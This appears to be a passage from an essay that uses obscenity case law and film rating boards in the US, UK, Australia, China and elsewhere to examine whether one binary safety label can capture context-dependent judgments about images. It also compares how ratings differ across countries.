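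Their disagreement matters for image platforms because a feed resembles the view from the road. Someone scrolling past a cropped still sees only the fragment, while the person who posted it knows the film. Burger's point supports a rule about where a fragment may appear without warning, but it does not support calling the film itself unsafe, and he relied on the film being available indoors. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company that runs a children's game may adopt Jacksonville's rule. Powell's list shows what kinds of harmless images a nudity detector catches, but not how many of them were in the films that drive-ins wanted to play.

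Jacksonville's rule was at least clear, whereas Dallas had relied more on human judgment. A board there classified films as suitable or not suitable for people under 16. It could find a film unsuitable if it judged that the film portrayed violence or sexual promiscuity in a way likely to encourage delinquency, for example by giving young people the impression that such behaviour was acceptable or desirable. The board found *Viva Maria!*, a comedy with Brigitte Bardot, unsuitable.

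In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* (1968), the Supreme Court held that these standards were too vague. They left "sexual promiscuity" undefined, and depending on one's morals it might cover any sex outside marriage. The Court worried that film-makers who could not work out what the words meant would make only innocuous films. Unlike Jacksonville's standards, the Dallas standards took account of how a film treated its subject, but they left the verdict to the board's own moral views. A classifier rule that allows nudity "where appropriate" is vague in the same way, while a rule that bans nipples ignores context, as Jacksonville's did.

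### One picture, two audiences

Under the principle of variable obscenity, the same material can be obscene for one audience and not for another. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to adults in *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), which concerned books written for people with sadomasochistic and other minority sexual interests. The defence argued that such books would disgust the average person and so could not appeal to that person's prurient interest. The Court rejected this argument. It held that when a publisher designs material for a particular sexual group and sells it mainly to that group, courts should assess its prurient appeal to the group's members instead of to the average person.

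Children are the more important example. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court refused to let a state ban books for everyone because they might corrupt the young. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which is unrelated to the publisher Ginzburg, it considered whether a state could ban sales to the young alone. Sam Ginsberg, who ran a stationery shop and luncheonette, had sold a 16-year-old boy magazines with pictures of nude women that were legal to sell to adults. The New York law protected anyone under 17 and adapted each part of the obscenity test to that audience. It covered nudity that appealed to the prurient interest of minors, offended adults' standards of what is suitable for minors, and was worthless for minors.

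The Court upheld the law, although it strongly doubted that the state's finding of harm to young readers was an accepted scientific fact. It also noted that parents remained free to buy the magazines for their children. Whether a shop could lawfully sell the same photograph therefore depended on the buyer. An adult could buy the magazine containing it, a 16-year-old boy could not, and the boy's mother could buy it and give it to him.

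The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) applied this division to the internet. A Texas law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law defines that material using Miller's three conditions, each adjusted to minors. The pornography industry challenged the law on behalf of adults, who have a right to see much of that material. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

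The justices agreed on the variable standard itself. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accepted that a state may keep such material from children and that adults have a constitutional right to it. They disagreed about the burden that telling the two groups apart places on adults. Some adults would rather go without than identify themselves to a pornographic website, and Kagan would have required Texas to show that no less burdensome method would work as well. The majority thought the burden modest and compared it to an age check in a shop, though it conceded that a website operator, unlike a shop clerk, can't look at the customer.

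Even "minors" proved too coarse a category. The two sides disagreed about whether material had to be obscene for every minor, including 17-year-olds, or for just one, even a toddler. The Court left the question open, but it doubted that a small child with no concept of sexuality has any prurient interest, and said the law couldn't conceivably reach a film rated PG-13 or R.

If a picture is lawful for adults but restricted for children, a platform that gives it only one label must either withhold it from adults, which *Butler* forbids a state to do, or show it to children. Separate labels for adults and children help only if the platform knows which audience it is serving, and *Paxton* shows that checking users' ages places a burden on adults.

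### Brennan's change of mind

Justice William Brennan wrote the *Roth* opinion and the leading opinions in *Jacobellis* and *Memoirs*, but by 1973 he had concluded that no wording from the Court, Congress or the states could adequately separate obscene material from protected expression. He said so in his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, a case about an adult cinema in Atlanta decided on the same day as *Miller*. Stewart, who had written nine years earlier that he knew hard-core pornography when he saw it, joined the dissent.

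Brennan's objections were practical. He wrote that nobody could say with certainty that something was obscene until five justices, "applying inevitably obscure standards, have pronounced it so". Sellers therefore could not know in advance whether they were breaking the law, and cautious ones would stop selling legal material. The courts were also swamped. He proposed to stop trying to identify obscenity for willing adults, and to allow restrictions only where children or unwilling viewers might be exposed.

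In his majority opinion in *Miller*, Burger asked how anyone could define what to keep from children if nobody can define obscenity for adults. Brennan's exceptions also require a line between permitted and prohibited material, and Brennan had not said how to draw it more precisely. Burger also denied that a law needs "god-like precision". Every criminal law has marginal cases, but other cases can still be clear.

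Burger was right that Brennan's remedy still requires a definition, but errors under it do less harm. Wrongly putting a photograph behind an age check inconveniences an adult, whereas wrongly calling it obscene can send the seller to prison. The Miller test has been workable enough to last. By 1982, 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, and the Supreme Court restated it in 2025 without any sign of wanting to replace it. But its survival doesn't show that different people applying it reach the same verdicts, and inconsistent verdicts were a large part of Brennan's complaint.

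### Juries do reach a verdict

The plainest evidence against this is that juries have to answer guilty or not guilty, and they generally do. *Miller* explicitly relied on juries to decide obscenity cases, as the law does for murder. It accepted that different juries may reach different conclusions about the same material, and held that this alone does not violate anyone's rights.

A binary answer is therefore workable at the end of a trial, but it settles less than a stored safety label would, because a jury decides only whether a particular person committed an offence by a particular sale or mailing. Miller tried to turn one ruling into a lasting label. A judge in Los Angeles County had already dismissed a prosecution over the same brochures, at least partly because the state had not presented the evidence it needed. Miller argued that once a court has found material not obscene, the state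 can never claim otherwise in another case. The Supreme Court did not accept this argument as a ground for appeal and left it for the California courts to consider.

Jurors also hear evidence and argument, presume innocence, and work under courts that can review their verdicts, as happened with the Georgia jury's verdict in *Jenkins*. The cases show that one yes or no is enough under claim (c), where whoever decides has both the rulebook and the context. They support claim (a), that one fixed label is enough for the image wherever it goes, much less.

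### The category judged without context

For sexual images of children, the Supreme Court removed most of the context that it had spent decades adding to obscenity law. Paul Ferber, who owned a sex shop in Manhattan, sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys engaged in sexual acts. New York prosecuted him under two laws, only one of which required proof that the films were obscene. The jury acquitted him on the obscenity counts and convicted him on the others for the same films. Ferber's lawyer later conceded that the films could have been found obscene under the Miller test.

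In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction for selling child pornography, without dissent. Prosecutors don't have to show that such material appeals to the average person's prurient interest or is patently offensive, and a jury need not consider the work as a whole. Community standards don't apply either, because a community's tolerance for sexual material has no bearing on whether someone abused a child to make it.

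The Court's main reason was that the harm begins with the child's abuse in front of the camera, before there is any audience. Most obscenity law instead concerns what a picture might do to the people who see it, so it matters who they are and what surrounds the picture. A serious artistic purpose or a tasteful presentation cannot undo the abuse. Circulation adds to the injury, because the film is a permanent record that the child has to live with, and sales give producers a reason to make more. In the notation of the previous section, changing the audience, the place or the date leaves J at 1.

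The Court also doubted that innocent uses, such as medical textbooks and *National Geographic* pictures, made up more than "a tiny fraction" of what the law covered. The loss to art was also small, since a film-maker could cast an adult who looked younger. The balance therefore came out the same way in nearly every instance, and the Court saw no need to weigh each one separately. This argument is as much about the likelihood and harm of errors as about morality, because q is very close to 1 for almost everything the law covers and a miss is far worse than a wrongful block.

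Several justices wanted some context to matter even here. Brennan would have protected pictures with serious artistic, scientific or medical value. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought a picture's value was irrelevant to an abused child, but suggested that clinical photographs, or pictures of rites that a culture widely approves, might not involve the harm. Her exception fits the Court's reasoning better than Brennan's because it depends on what happened to the child, not on what the viewer gains. Justice John Paul Stevens considered how the films were used, and thought that showing Ferber's two films to a legislative committee or to researchers could not be a crime.

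Child pornography is a narrower category than nudity. The New York law covered sexual acts and "lewd exhibition of the genitals", so it would not cover Powell's example of a baby on a drive-in screen, and someone still has to distinguish a lewd picture from a family snapshot. Even when the audience and the surrounding work are disregarded, the pixels are not enough to classify a picture, because whether the person was under the legal age is a fact about the production. Of two pictures that look alike, one can belong to the category and the other not.

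For generated images, the decisive fact may be whether a real child was involved. *Ferber* preserved constitutional protection for depictions that are not obscene and involve no live performance or recording of one. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court relied on that limit when it struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show minors. States may still punish the sale of obscene images of invented children. A platform that blocks every sexual image of an apparent child goes further than *Ferber*'s reasoning about production. It has good reason to, because its reviewers often can't tell whether a real child was abused, and letting through a record of abuse is much worse than blocking a fabricated picture.

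## How film boards reach a rating and where their decisions are disputed

A film board judges every film that distributors submit, usually before the public sees it, whereas an obscenity court considers a work only after somebody has sold or shown it and a prosecutor has objected. Most parents who rely on a board's decision never read the reasons for it. In these respects, a board resembles a safety classifier more than a court does. Most boards now choose from a scale of ratings, but Hollywood used a single pass-or-fail verdict for more than thirty years, and China still does.

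### One verdict for every audience

The Hollywood studios adopted the Production Code, a set of moral rules for films, largely to avoid government censorship. About 100 American cities already had censorship laws, according to a history of the Code from Santa Barbara City College. From 1934 the studios' trade body, later renamed the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), enforced the Code with a seal of approval, and its members agreed not to distribute films without it. The seal had no age categories, so each decision applied to both children and adults.

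*The Decline of the Code* attributes the seal's loss of authority to more liberal public attitudes, explicit foreign films, competition from television and a few films in particular. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the guarantee of free speech covers films. The next year *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that was racy for its time, was one of the first major American films to open without a seal. In 1964 *The Pawnbroker*, a drama about a Holocaust survivor, successfully challenged the Code's ban on nudity.

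Soon after Jack Valenti became head of the MPAA in 1966, he had to rule on *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, an adaptation of Edward Albee's play about a bitter marriage. Under a pass-or-fail system, he could either cut the swearing that gave the film its force or reject a serious work. According to the Austin Film Society's *50 Years Ago Today* (2016), he had the word "screw" removed, left the other shocking dialogue alone, and let the film open with an advisory label about its language and themes. The same year, according to *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, the Code office gained the power to mark films "suggested for mature audiences", so the seal was no longer strictly binary.

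The Code failed over Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up*. The Code office refused the film a seal because of its nudity, and Valenti backed the refusal, but Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released it through a subsidiary. Valenti's account, the MPAA's *How It All Began*, also cites the Supreme Court's ruling of April 1968 that states and cities may keep from children what they cannot deny to adults. A seal that ignored age would be little use to cities if they were going to classify films for children, as Dallas had tried to do.

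In November 1968 the MPAA replaced the seal with four ratings: G, M (which later became PG), R and X. *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019) notes that the men who had enforced the Code also assigned the new ratings. By one estimate an X cut a film's attendance by half and an R cut it by a fifth, so producers had good reason to keep consulting the board about what to remove. Age ratings let adults see more films, but studios now had several boundaries to negotiate over instead of one.

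China has no direct equivalent of these ratings. Under its Film Industry Promotion Law, a company submits the completed film to the national or provincial film authority and needs a Permit for Public Projection, as *Examination of Film* explains. PEN America's *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020) reports that in 2018 the government moved control of cinema to the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. China Film Insider's *The CFI Guide to Film Production in China* describes a group of 19 to 36 censors, who make the choices that a rating would leave to viewers.

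China's film law tells film-makers not to "promote cults and superstitions" or "defame national excellent cultural traditions". *Dealing with China's Cinema Censorship*, in The World of Chinese, points out that such broad wording leaves much to officials' discretion. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, argues that the censors also use the process to push films towards propaganda. A single permit therefore covers both what might upset a child and what might displease the Party, and the public can't tell from it which consideration mattered.

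China's binary verdict has outlasted Hollywood's because nobody may show a film in China without state approval, whereas Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer could get around the Code by using a subsidiary. The difference has little to do with accuracy. The Code's collapse is good evidence that one verdict for all ages did not satisfy American film-makers and audiences in the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people cannot get around a verdict, as most users of an image generator cannot.

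### How Australia's Board rates a film

Australia's Classification Board, a statutory body independent of the government, publishes enough of its reasoning for outsiders to follow a rating step by step. According to its 2024–25 annual report (Classification Board, 2025), members take notes on the most striking moments while they watch. They assess six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. For each element, they consider context (whether the story or its themes justify the material) and impact (how strongly it affects the viewer).

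Impact depends partly on detail, which covers how much the film shows and how, including close-ups, slow motion and repetition. Tone also matters, since the same event can be funny or menacing. So does treatment, the artistic handling of the material: a realistic style feels close to life, while a stylised one keeps viewers aware that they are watching something unreal. The Board then places the impact on a scale:

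| Category | Highest impact allowed | Who may watch | A film from the 2024–25 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | Very mild | Anyone | *Mithde*: a fight with armed men, but no visible blows or blood |
| PG | Mild | Anyone, with parental guidance advised under 15 | *Superboys of Malegaon*: a friendship breaks down, but the treatment is light |
| M | Moderate | Anyone, but not recommended under 15 | *I, the Executioner*: murder victims in photographs |
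| MA 15+ | Strong | Under 15 only with a parent or guardian | *Sinners*: bloody vampire attacks and three sex scenes |
| R 18+ | High | Adults | *Terrifier 3*: a killer skins a man's face in close-up |

A separate category, X 18+, is for real sex between consenting adults. The Board doesn't state its method as a formula, but in its worked examples the strongest element sets the rating:

$$\text{impact of the film} = \max_k I_k$$

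where I_k is the impact of element k. The Hicklin test also used a maximum, but it took the worst passage in isolation. The Board takes the maximum only after context, detail, tone and treatment have raised or lowered each element's impact.

*I, the Executioner* is a Korean crime film about a serial killer who targets people who have escaped justice. The Board judged its themes of murder and vigilantism moderate. The film shows several dead bodies, sometimes with large pools of blood, but they appear in still photographs on phones and computers or on a screen in a police briefing room. The Board decided this reduced their impact. A drug injection happens below the edge of the frame, and the preparation scene is brief and undetailed, so the Board judged drug use moderate too. No element was strong enough for MA 15+, so the film received an M.

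If a classifier received only the crime-scene photograph, its input would show a large pool of blood but not the phone displaying it. Given the whole frame, it could detect the phone, but it would still need to have learned that a picture of a picture is milder. The Board's view is plausible, but the report presents it as the members' judgment and cites no measurements of viewers' reactions.

The vampire film *Sinners* reached MA 15+ on two separate grounds, violence and sex. The vampire attacks involve biting, stabbing and shooting, with plenty of blood. The film has no nudity, but the Board found that its three sex scenes and its sexual dialogue had a cumulative impact just above the limit for M. Scoring each frame separately and keeping the highest score could miss this impact, because it comes from repetition. Coarse language can also have a cumulative impact. The Board counted more than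 434 uses of strong coarse language in the 139 minutes of *Anora*, about three a minute, and that alone was enough for MA 15+.

The last step is consumer advice, a short phrase that usually names the elements responsible for the rating. For *Sinners* it is "Strong horror violence, blood and gore and sex scenes". For *Anora*, which has the same rating, it mentions frequent coarse language, sex scenes and nudity. A family that tolerates swearing but not gore can use the advice to choose between them. The lingerie shop and the medical publisher in Song and colleagues' benchmark had a similar problem with a single scale, which a stated reason addresses in a way that a finer scale could not.

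Adding categories also has drawbacks. In a submission to a government review, the Classification Board (2026) opposed a new PG-13 rating unless industry and the public overwhelmingly wanted it, because the thresholds for PG, M and MA 15+ would all have to move. Each new boundary also creates another place where two similar films can get different ratings.

### What the British board looks for

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films U, PG, 12A, 15 or 18. A child under 12 may see a 12A film at the cinema with an adult, while 15 and 18 are firm age limits. Advanced Television's *BBFC classified record number of movies in 2025* (2026) reports that the BBFC rated 1,315 feature films for cinemas that year, giving 35% of them a 12A, 45% a 15 and 4% an 18. Converting these ratings into a binary label would require a cutoff, and a cutoff at 15 would label 49% of the films as unsafe,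 compared with 4% for a cutoff at 18.

The BBFC explains several borderline decisions in its guide to sexual violence. At 12A a film may only imply rape. At 15 it may go further, but not in detail or at length. Two visually discreet films about child abuse received different ratings. One of them, *The Color Purple*, a film of the stage musical classified in 2024, got a 12A. The BBFC noted that the film clearly condemns the abusers, doesn't state how young the heroine is in the early scenes, and has many uplifting songs that keep it from becoming too bleak.

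The distributor of *Sound of Freedom*, a thriller about child trafficking, also asked for a 12A. The BBFC acknowledged that the film highlights the rescuers' efforts, but gave it a 15. Its reasons were that trafficking is the central theme, the tone is sombre, and the board's research had found that threats young people can imagine happening to them are more distressing than fantastical ones.

In *Tár*, about a conductor who grooms younger women, most of the abuse happens off-screen. The BBFC still gave it a 15, partly because the conductor is likeable at first and younger viewers might not recognise the behaviour as abuse. These ratings depended mostly on the story, the tone and the film's attitude to the abuser, which a single frame would rarely show.

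Context doesn't always lower a rating. *The Last Duel*, set in medieval France, shows a rape from the points of view of both the attacker and the victim. A historical setting can lower a film's rating for other kinds of content, but the BBFC's research found that it doesn't make scenes of sexual violence less distressing. The BBFC rated the film 18. A rule that always lowered the rating for a historical setting would have rated it too low by the board's own criteria.

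Besides setting age ratings, the BBFC can decide whether anyone may see a film in its submitted form. Its guidelines say that adults should be free to choose their own entertainment, but it may require cuts or refuse a work if the material seems to risk harm to individuals or, through viewers' behaviour, to society. One example is realistic sexual violence presented in a way that encourages imitation or weakens viewers' empathy.

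The board bases its guidelines on regular public consultation, most recently with 12,000 people. Its own survey found that more than four in five parents agree with its decisions all or most of the time. Parents who agree with most ratings can, however, still object to those near the boundary between two categories.

### *Blue Valentine* and the treatment of sex

In the United States, the MPAA's Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) assigns the ratings. An NC-17, which replaced the X, keeps children out even if a parent comes with them, unlike an R. Some cinemas refuse to show NC-17 films. Variety's *MPAA More Than Half of All Movies in the Past 50 Years* (2018) counts 524 films rated X or NC-17 in half a century and attributes the low number to cinemas' reluctance to show them.

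In 2010 CARA gave *Blue Valentine*, a drama about a failing marriage, an NC-17 for "a scene of explicit sexual content". The distributor, the Weinstein Company, attributed the rating to a scene in which the husband performs oral sex on his wife. The Los Angeles Times' *'Blue Valentine' wins an 'R' rating on appeal* (2010) reports the company's argument that the scene contained no nudity, was not exploitative, and was integral to how the couple's relationship develops. The director, Derek Cianfrance, said he could not alter the scene without undermining the film.

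The company also gave the appeals board a dossier of about 200 pages and reported that about 80% of a test audience in Kansas City thought the film deserved an R. That figure is weak evidence because a company with money at stake organised the screening. The 14-member appeals board changed the rating to an R for "strong graphic sexual content, language and a beating", without requiring the company to cut the scene. CARA and the appeals board had both seen the whole film, so missing context does not explain their disagreement.

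Such reversals are rare as a share of all ratings. Variety's figures for fifty years show 428 appeals, or 1.4% of ratings, of which 165 (about 39%) succeeded in changing the rating. This success rate can't be applied to CARA's ratings as a whole, because distributors appeal only when they think they have a case. Distributors also have little reason to complain that a rating is too lenient, so the record provides almost no information about errors in that direction.

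Critics had long accused the MPAA of being strict about sex and swearing while allowing large amounts of violence, and of being inconsistent. /Film's *MPAA Overturns NC-17 Rating For 'Blue Valentine'* points to *Black Swan*, which had received an R despite a sex scene similar to the one in *Blue Valentine*.

The MPAA answers the first charge by saying that ratings should reflect what parents think. The Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) reports that parents in a survey the MPAA commissioned were more concerned about sexual content than about violence or language. Most would give an R to a film that used the F-word three or more times. Charles Rivkin, then the MPAA's chairman, said, "We need to capture what America is thinking." Joan Graves, who chaired CARA, said in an MPAA statement (2018) that complaints often came from misconceptions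 about the ratings' purpose.

This is a reasonable defence if the rating is meant to predict parents' reactions. It doesn't answer someone who thinks violence harms children more, because a survey of parents' concerns doesn't measure harm. It also doesn't address the comparison with *Black Swan*, because both scenes are sexual and greater concern about sex would count against both.

In 2026, the government review proposed that Australia's standards rely more on evidence of harm and less on morality. In its submission, Australia's Board supported a balance between the two but warned that relying on evidence of harm alone might give audiences less protection, including from very violent material. Labels based on parents' opinions could therefore differ from labels based on evidence of harm, even if both were perfectly accurate.

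### Refusal, the line that stays binary

Graded systems still include one yes-or-no decision, which is whether to admit a work to the scale. In Australia, nobody may sell, hire, advertise or exhibit a film that the Board has classified RC (Refused Classification). According to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, it is also illegal to host or share such material online. One ground for refusal covers films that offend against generally accepted standards "to the extent that they should not be classified", which is partly circular.

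The Classification Board refused no commercial films in 2024–25. The difficult cases were short online videos, which are much closer to what image platforms handle. On 11 September 2025 the Board received a five-second video of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, at a university event in Utah. Records released by the Board show that two members unanimously refused the video the same day.

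X Corp, which runs the social network X, applied for a review. It argued that the violence was momentary, the weapon was not visible, and the clip was a neutral record of a notorious event, with no slow motion or replays. The eSafety Commissioner replied that the camera was close to Kirk and facing him, that viewers could see the wound and hear the crowd's distress, and that the clip was too graphic even though it was short.

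Three members of a separate Classification Review Board then considered the video afresh. A majority gave it an R 18+ and a minority would have refused it. Both sides set out their reasons in the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board's decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05226* (2025):

| Issue | Majority: R 18+ | Minority: refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera distance | Far enough away to obscure much of the detail | So close that the bullet's impact is audible |
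| Brevity | Leaves little time for detail | Makes the death more shocking |
| Public value | Informs reporting and debate about gun violence | Adds nothing to people's understanding of the event |
| Risk that children will see it | Refusing it for this reason would make R 18+ meaningless | The duty to protect children counts in favour of refusal |

Under the guidelines, a depiction of real violence with a high impact is refused classification if it is "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive". Both sides accepted that the violence was real and that its impact was at least high, but they disagreed about whether those three adjectives applied. Three of the five people who voted on the video, counting the original panel, wanted to refuse it classification, yet the final decision was R 18+. The two original panel members had not heard X's arguments, but the three reviewers all had the same video,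 rulebook and submissions.

Their split is evidence against the strongest form of claim (c), that one label suffices once the judge has the rulebook and the context. The majority called the impact "high" and the minority called it "very high". Whether any adult in Australia could lawfully share the video depended on that small difference and on the three adjectives. The split concerns a single video that someone had chosen to appeal, so it can't show how often informed judges disagree.

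On the same day, the Review Board also reversed the refusal of a video showing the fatal stabbing of Iryna Zarutska on an American train. In the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board's decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242* (2025), the majority relied partly on the blurring that hid the knife, and noted that the footage came from a fixed security camera, a "chance observer" of the attack. It added that a version without blurring, or with added sound effects or commentary, might have to be refused, so a small edit could change whether footage of the same event is allowed.

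In May 2026 the Review Board considered a 73-second video of the aftermath of the mass shooting at Bondi, in Sydney, the previous December. This time a majority refused the video and a minority preferred R 18+. X argued that a refusal would be inconsistent with the three reversals in December, one of which concerned a second video of the Kirk shooting. The majority answered, in the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026), that each work must be assessed on its own merits. The Bondi video lingered on identifiable victims at close range, without their apparent awareness or consent, and showed a recent event in Australia.

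The two decisions are harder to reconcile on editing. In December the majority treated the lack of editing in the Kirk video as a reason for leniency, because nobody had added close-ups or slow motion. In May the majority wrote that the lack of editing made the Bondi video rawer and increased its impact. The two views are compatible if the close-up itself matters, however it was made, because the person filming at Bondi had moved in on the victims. But some of the difference may come from who was judging, because the government had appointed a new convenor, a deputy convenor and four new members between the two decisions. A classifier trained on the December verdicts could have learned that unedited footage is milder, and it would then have underrated the impact of the Bondi video.

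## How verdicts on the same material differ between places

Sweden's film board gave an age rating of 7 to *Sex Tape*, an American comedy about a couple whose home video reaches other people, and 11 to Disney's fairy tale *Maleficent*. Britain's BBFC rated *Sex Tape* 15 and *Maleficent* PG. Both films appear in *International comparison* (2016), a list of twelve titles in seven European countries from the Slovenian rating site Gledoskop.

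Two boards may rate a film differently because their countries hold different values, or because the boards have different categories to choose from. Germany's film-rating body offers only 0, 6, 12, 16 and 18, according to FSK's *All information and services at a glance*, so a film that the British would give a 15 has to become a 12 or a 16 there. But suppose that boards A and B ranked films in the same order and only drew their lines in different places. Then no pair of films x and y would satisfy

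$$r_A(x) > r_A(y) \quad\text{and}\quad r_B(x) < r_B(y)$$

where r is the rating on each board's own scale. *Sex Tape* and *Maleficent* satisfy it for Britain and Sweden, so no table for converting British ratings into Swedish ones could get both films right. One pair could be a fluke, and larger samples are a better guide.

### What different boards take seriously

In 2014 Price, Palsson and Gentile compared how much weight countries give to violence, sex and profanity when they assign a mature rating. They used international ratings for more than 1,000 films and content scores from two companies, Screen It and Kids in Mind. The United States and Asian countries put the most weight on sex. Scandinavian countries put the least on sex and the most on violence. Among English-speaking countries, the United States put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence.

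Price and colleagues found the American approach puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. The MPAA's stated aim of matching parents' views may explain the approach.

A newer analysis covers 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023 and 44 national rating bodies. Stephen Follows, who researches the film industry, numbered each country's ratings from mildest to strictest and correlated them with the amount of violence and of sex in each film. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise in perfect step with the content, and 0 would mean no link. These figures come from Follows, in *Which countries care most about violence in movies*, and from a companion article, *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*

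| Country | Correlation with violence | Correlation with sexual content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Comparing boards down a column is risky because a board that puts nearly every film in one category will usually show weak correlations whatever its values are. This may partly explain why France scores only 0.28 for sex. Comparing along a row is safer because a board uses the same categories for both kinds of content. Sweden's ratings correlate closely with violence and hardly at all with sex, while Singapore's correlate more with sex than with violence. Follows built the content measures partly from American and British boards' own data, so they may reflect what those boards notice. Even so, two studies with different content scores found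 the same Scandinavian pattern, which is good evidence of a difference in values.

### Why some countries restrict more

How strict a board is overall is a separate matter. Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, compared mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, that nine countries rated between 1996 and 2000. They converted each rating into the youngest age at which a child could see the film without an adult, and then matched films shown in the United States with the same films abroad:

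| Country | Films in common | Mean age there | Mean age in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 156 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Sweden | 107 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| Spain | 122 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Italy | 26 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
| France | 93 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

The differences remained among films with the same running time in both countries, so cuts probably don't explain them. The paper also reports that Italy rated 19% of the films for all ages, but this contradicts the average age rating of 2.7 it gives for Italy. Italy's lowest restriction was 14, and restricting 5 of the 26 films (19%) at that age would produce an average of 2.7. The 19% is therefore more likely the share of films that Italy restricted.

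Some of Australia's apparent strictness comes from how Leenders and Eliashberg converted ratings to minimum ages. They counted its M as 15, although M is only a recommendation. In another reversal among their examples, Sweden rated the monster film *Godzilla* more strictly (11) than the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* (all ages), while Australia rated the comedy more strictly (M) than *Godzilla* (PG).

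They then estimated what affects the age rating. Violence added about 3.0 years, gore 2.6 and sex 1.7. Bad language added 0.8, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Having experts such as psychologists on the board was associated with ratings 8.3 years lower, the largest effect. Each extra board member was associated with a rise of 0.2 years, and industry representation made no clear difference.

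Leenders and Eliashberg suggest that a government could adjust strictness by changing who sits on the board, but the evidence is thin. Only France and Italy had experts such as psychologists on their boards, so the estimate can't separate the effect of those experts from anything else that distinguishes the two countries. The model also uses six national characteristics, three describing the board and three the culture, to explain differences among only nine countries. Having hundreds of films in the data doesn't help much, because the same board rates every film in a country.

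### When the categories make the difference

Australia had no adults-only category for video games until 2013. In 2012, only 14% of its game ratings were broadly consistent with New Zealand's, according to the New Zealand Classification Office's *Comparing classifications 2012 & 2013* (2014). The next year, with the new R 18+ rating available, 49% were. The two years involved different games, but Australians' views of violence are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

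American game ratings were the least restrictive in the comparison because no law enforces them in the United States. In Ontario, Canada, the same ratings had legal force, and they were stricter there than New Zealand's. Only 18% of American film ratings were consistent with New Zealand's, compared with 75% of British ones. One reason is that the sample consisted of films for mature audiences, and the American board gave 87% of them an R, while New Zealand could divide them among R13, R15, R16 and R18.

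In Belgium's German-speaking Community, the same footage can receive a different rating depending on the language of its soundtrack. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that cinemas there use German ratings for foreign films that are in German or dubbed into it. For other foreign films, they use the general Belgian system, which comes from the Netherlands.

Rating boards differ in how evenly they use their categories. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) is a benchmark of subtitles from 1,012 films, with ratings from the same ten countries. The most common rating covers 72% of the films in France but only 31% in Brazil. When nine language models predicted the French ratings from the subtitles, eight did worse than always guessing the most common rating, and 95.3% of the errors were too strict. A model that has learned what "suitable for children" means from text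 from around the world may apply a stricter standard than the French board.

Category differences are the easier kind to handle, because a board can describe the content once and let a program apply each country's rules. The BBFC (2025) has built a tool called CLEARD to produce ratings for several countries from a single viewing, and Germany's FSK has sought official accreditation for it. This approach only works if the description covers everything that each country's rules consider. For example, a program can't produce an American rating from a description that leaves out swearing.

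### Five films and the extremes

The next table includes a film that the American board restricted for its language alone, *The King's Speech*.

| Film | United States | United Kingdom | France | A fourth country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Terrifier 3* | Unrated | 18 | 18 | Australia: R 18+ |
| *Blue Is the Warmest Colour* | NC-17 | 18 | 12 | Australia: R 18+ |
| *The King's Speech* | R | 12A | All ages | Australia: M |
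| *Sex Tape* | R | 15 | All ages | Sweden: 7 |
| *The Expendables 3* | PG-13 | 12A | All ages | Sweden: 15 |

*The King's Speech* is about George VI's stammer, and the king swears repeatedly during a speech-therapy exercise. The BBFC first rated the film 15. After the distributor appealed, the board lowered the rating to 12A because the swearing was part of the therapy and the king didn't aim it at anyone. The American board gave less weight to the reason for the swearing and kept its R rating, which it normally gives to any film that uses the strongest sexual swearword more than once.

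Regulators agreed much more about *Terrifier 3*, in which a killer clown attacks people at Christmas. Australian Classification's *Damien Leone's Terrifier 3* rates the impact of the film's violence and themes as high, its sex as strong and its nudity as moderate. The Government of Alberta (2024) put the film in its Restricted category for gory violence, and also cited sexual content and coarse language. The New Zealand Classification Office's *Terrifier 3* (2024) warns of extreme violence throughout, and notes some viewers may consider a chainsaw attack on a naked couple sexualised violence.

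France's decision is the most informative because its board so rarely restricts films. Mouriquand (2024) reports in *Non merci! France issues rare ban for horror film 'Terrifier 3'* that no horror film had received an under-18 ban there since *Saw III* in 2006. The distributors objected that the violence was theatrical and unrealistic, and that *Terrifier 2* had caused no trouble with a 16 rating.

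The line between 16 and 18 had already been disputed in France. *Withdrawal of operating licence for film carrying only a ban on showing* (Blocman, 2015) describes an association's challenge to the 16 rating that the culture minister had given *Saw 3D*. France's highest administrative court ruled for the association. In the United States, *Terrifier 3* was released unrated. Dexerto's *How old do you need to be to watch Terrifier 3?* explains that many cinemas there admitted under-17s only with an adult guardian, so a 16-year-old could see the film at those cinemas with a parent but could not see it at all in France.

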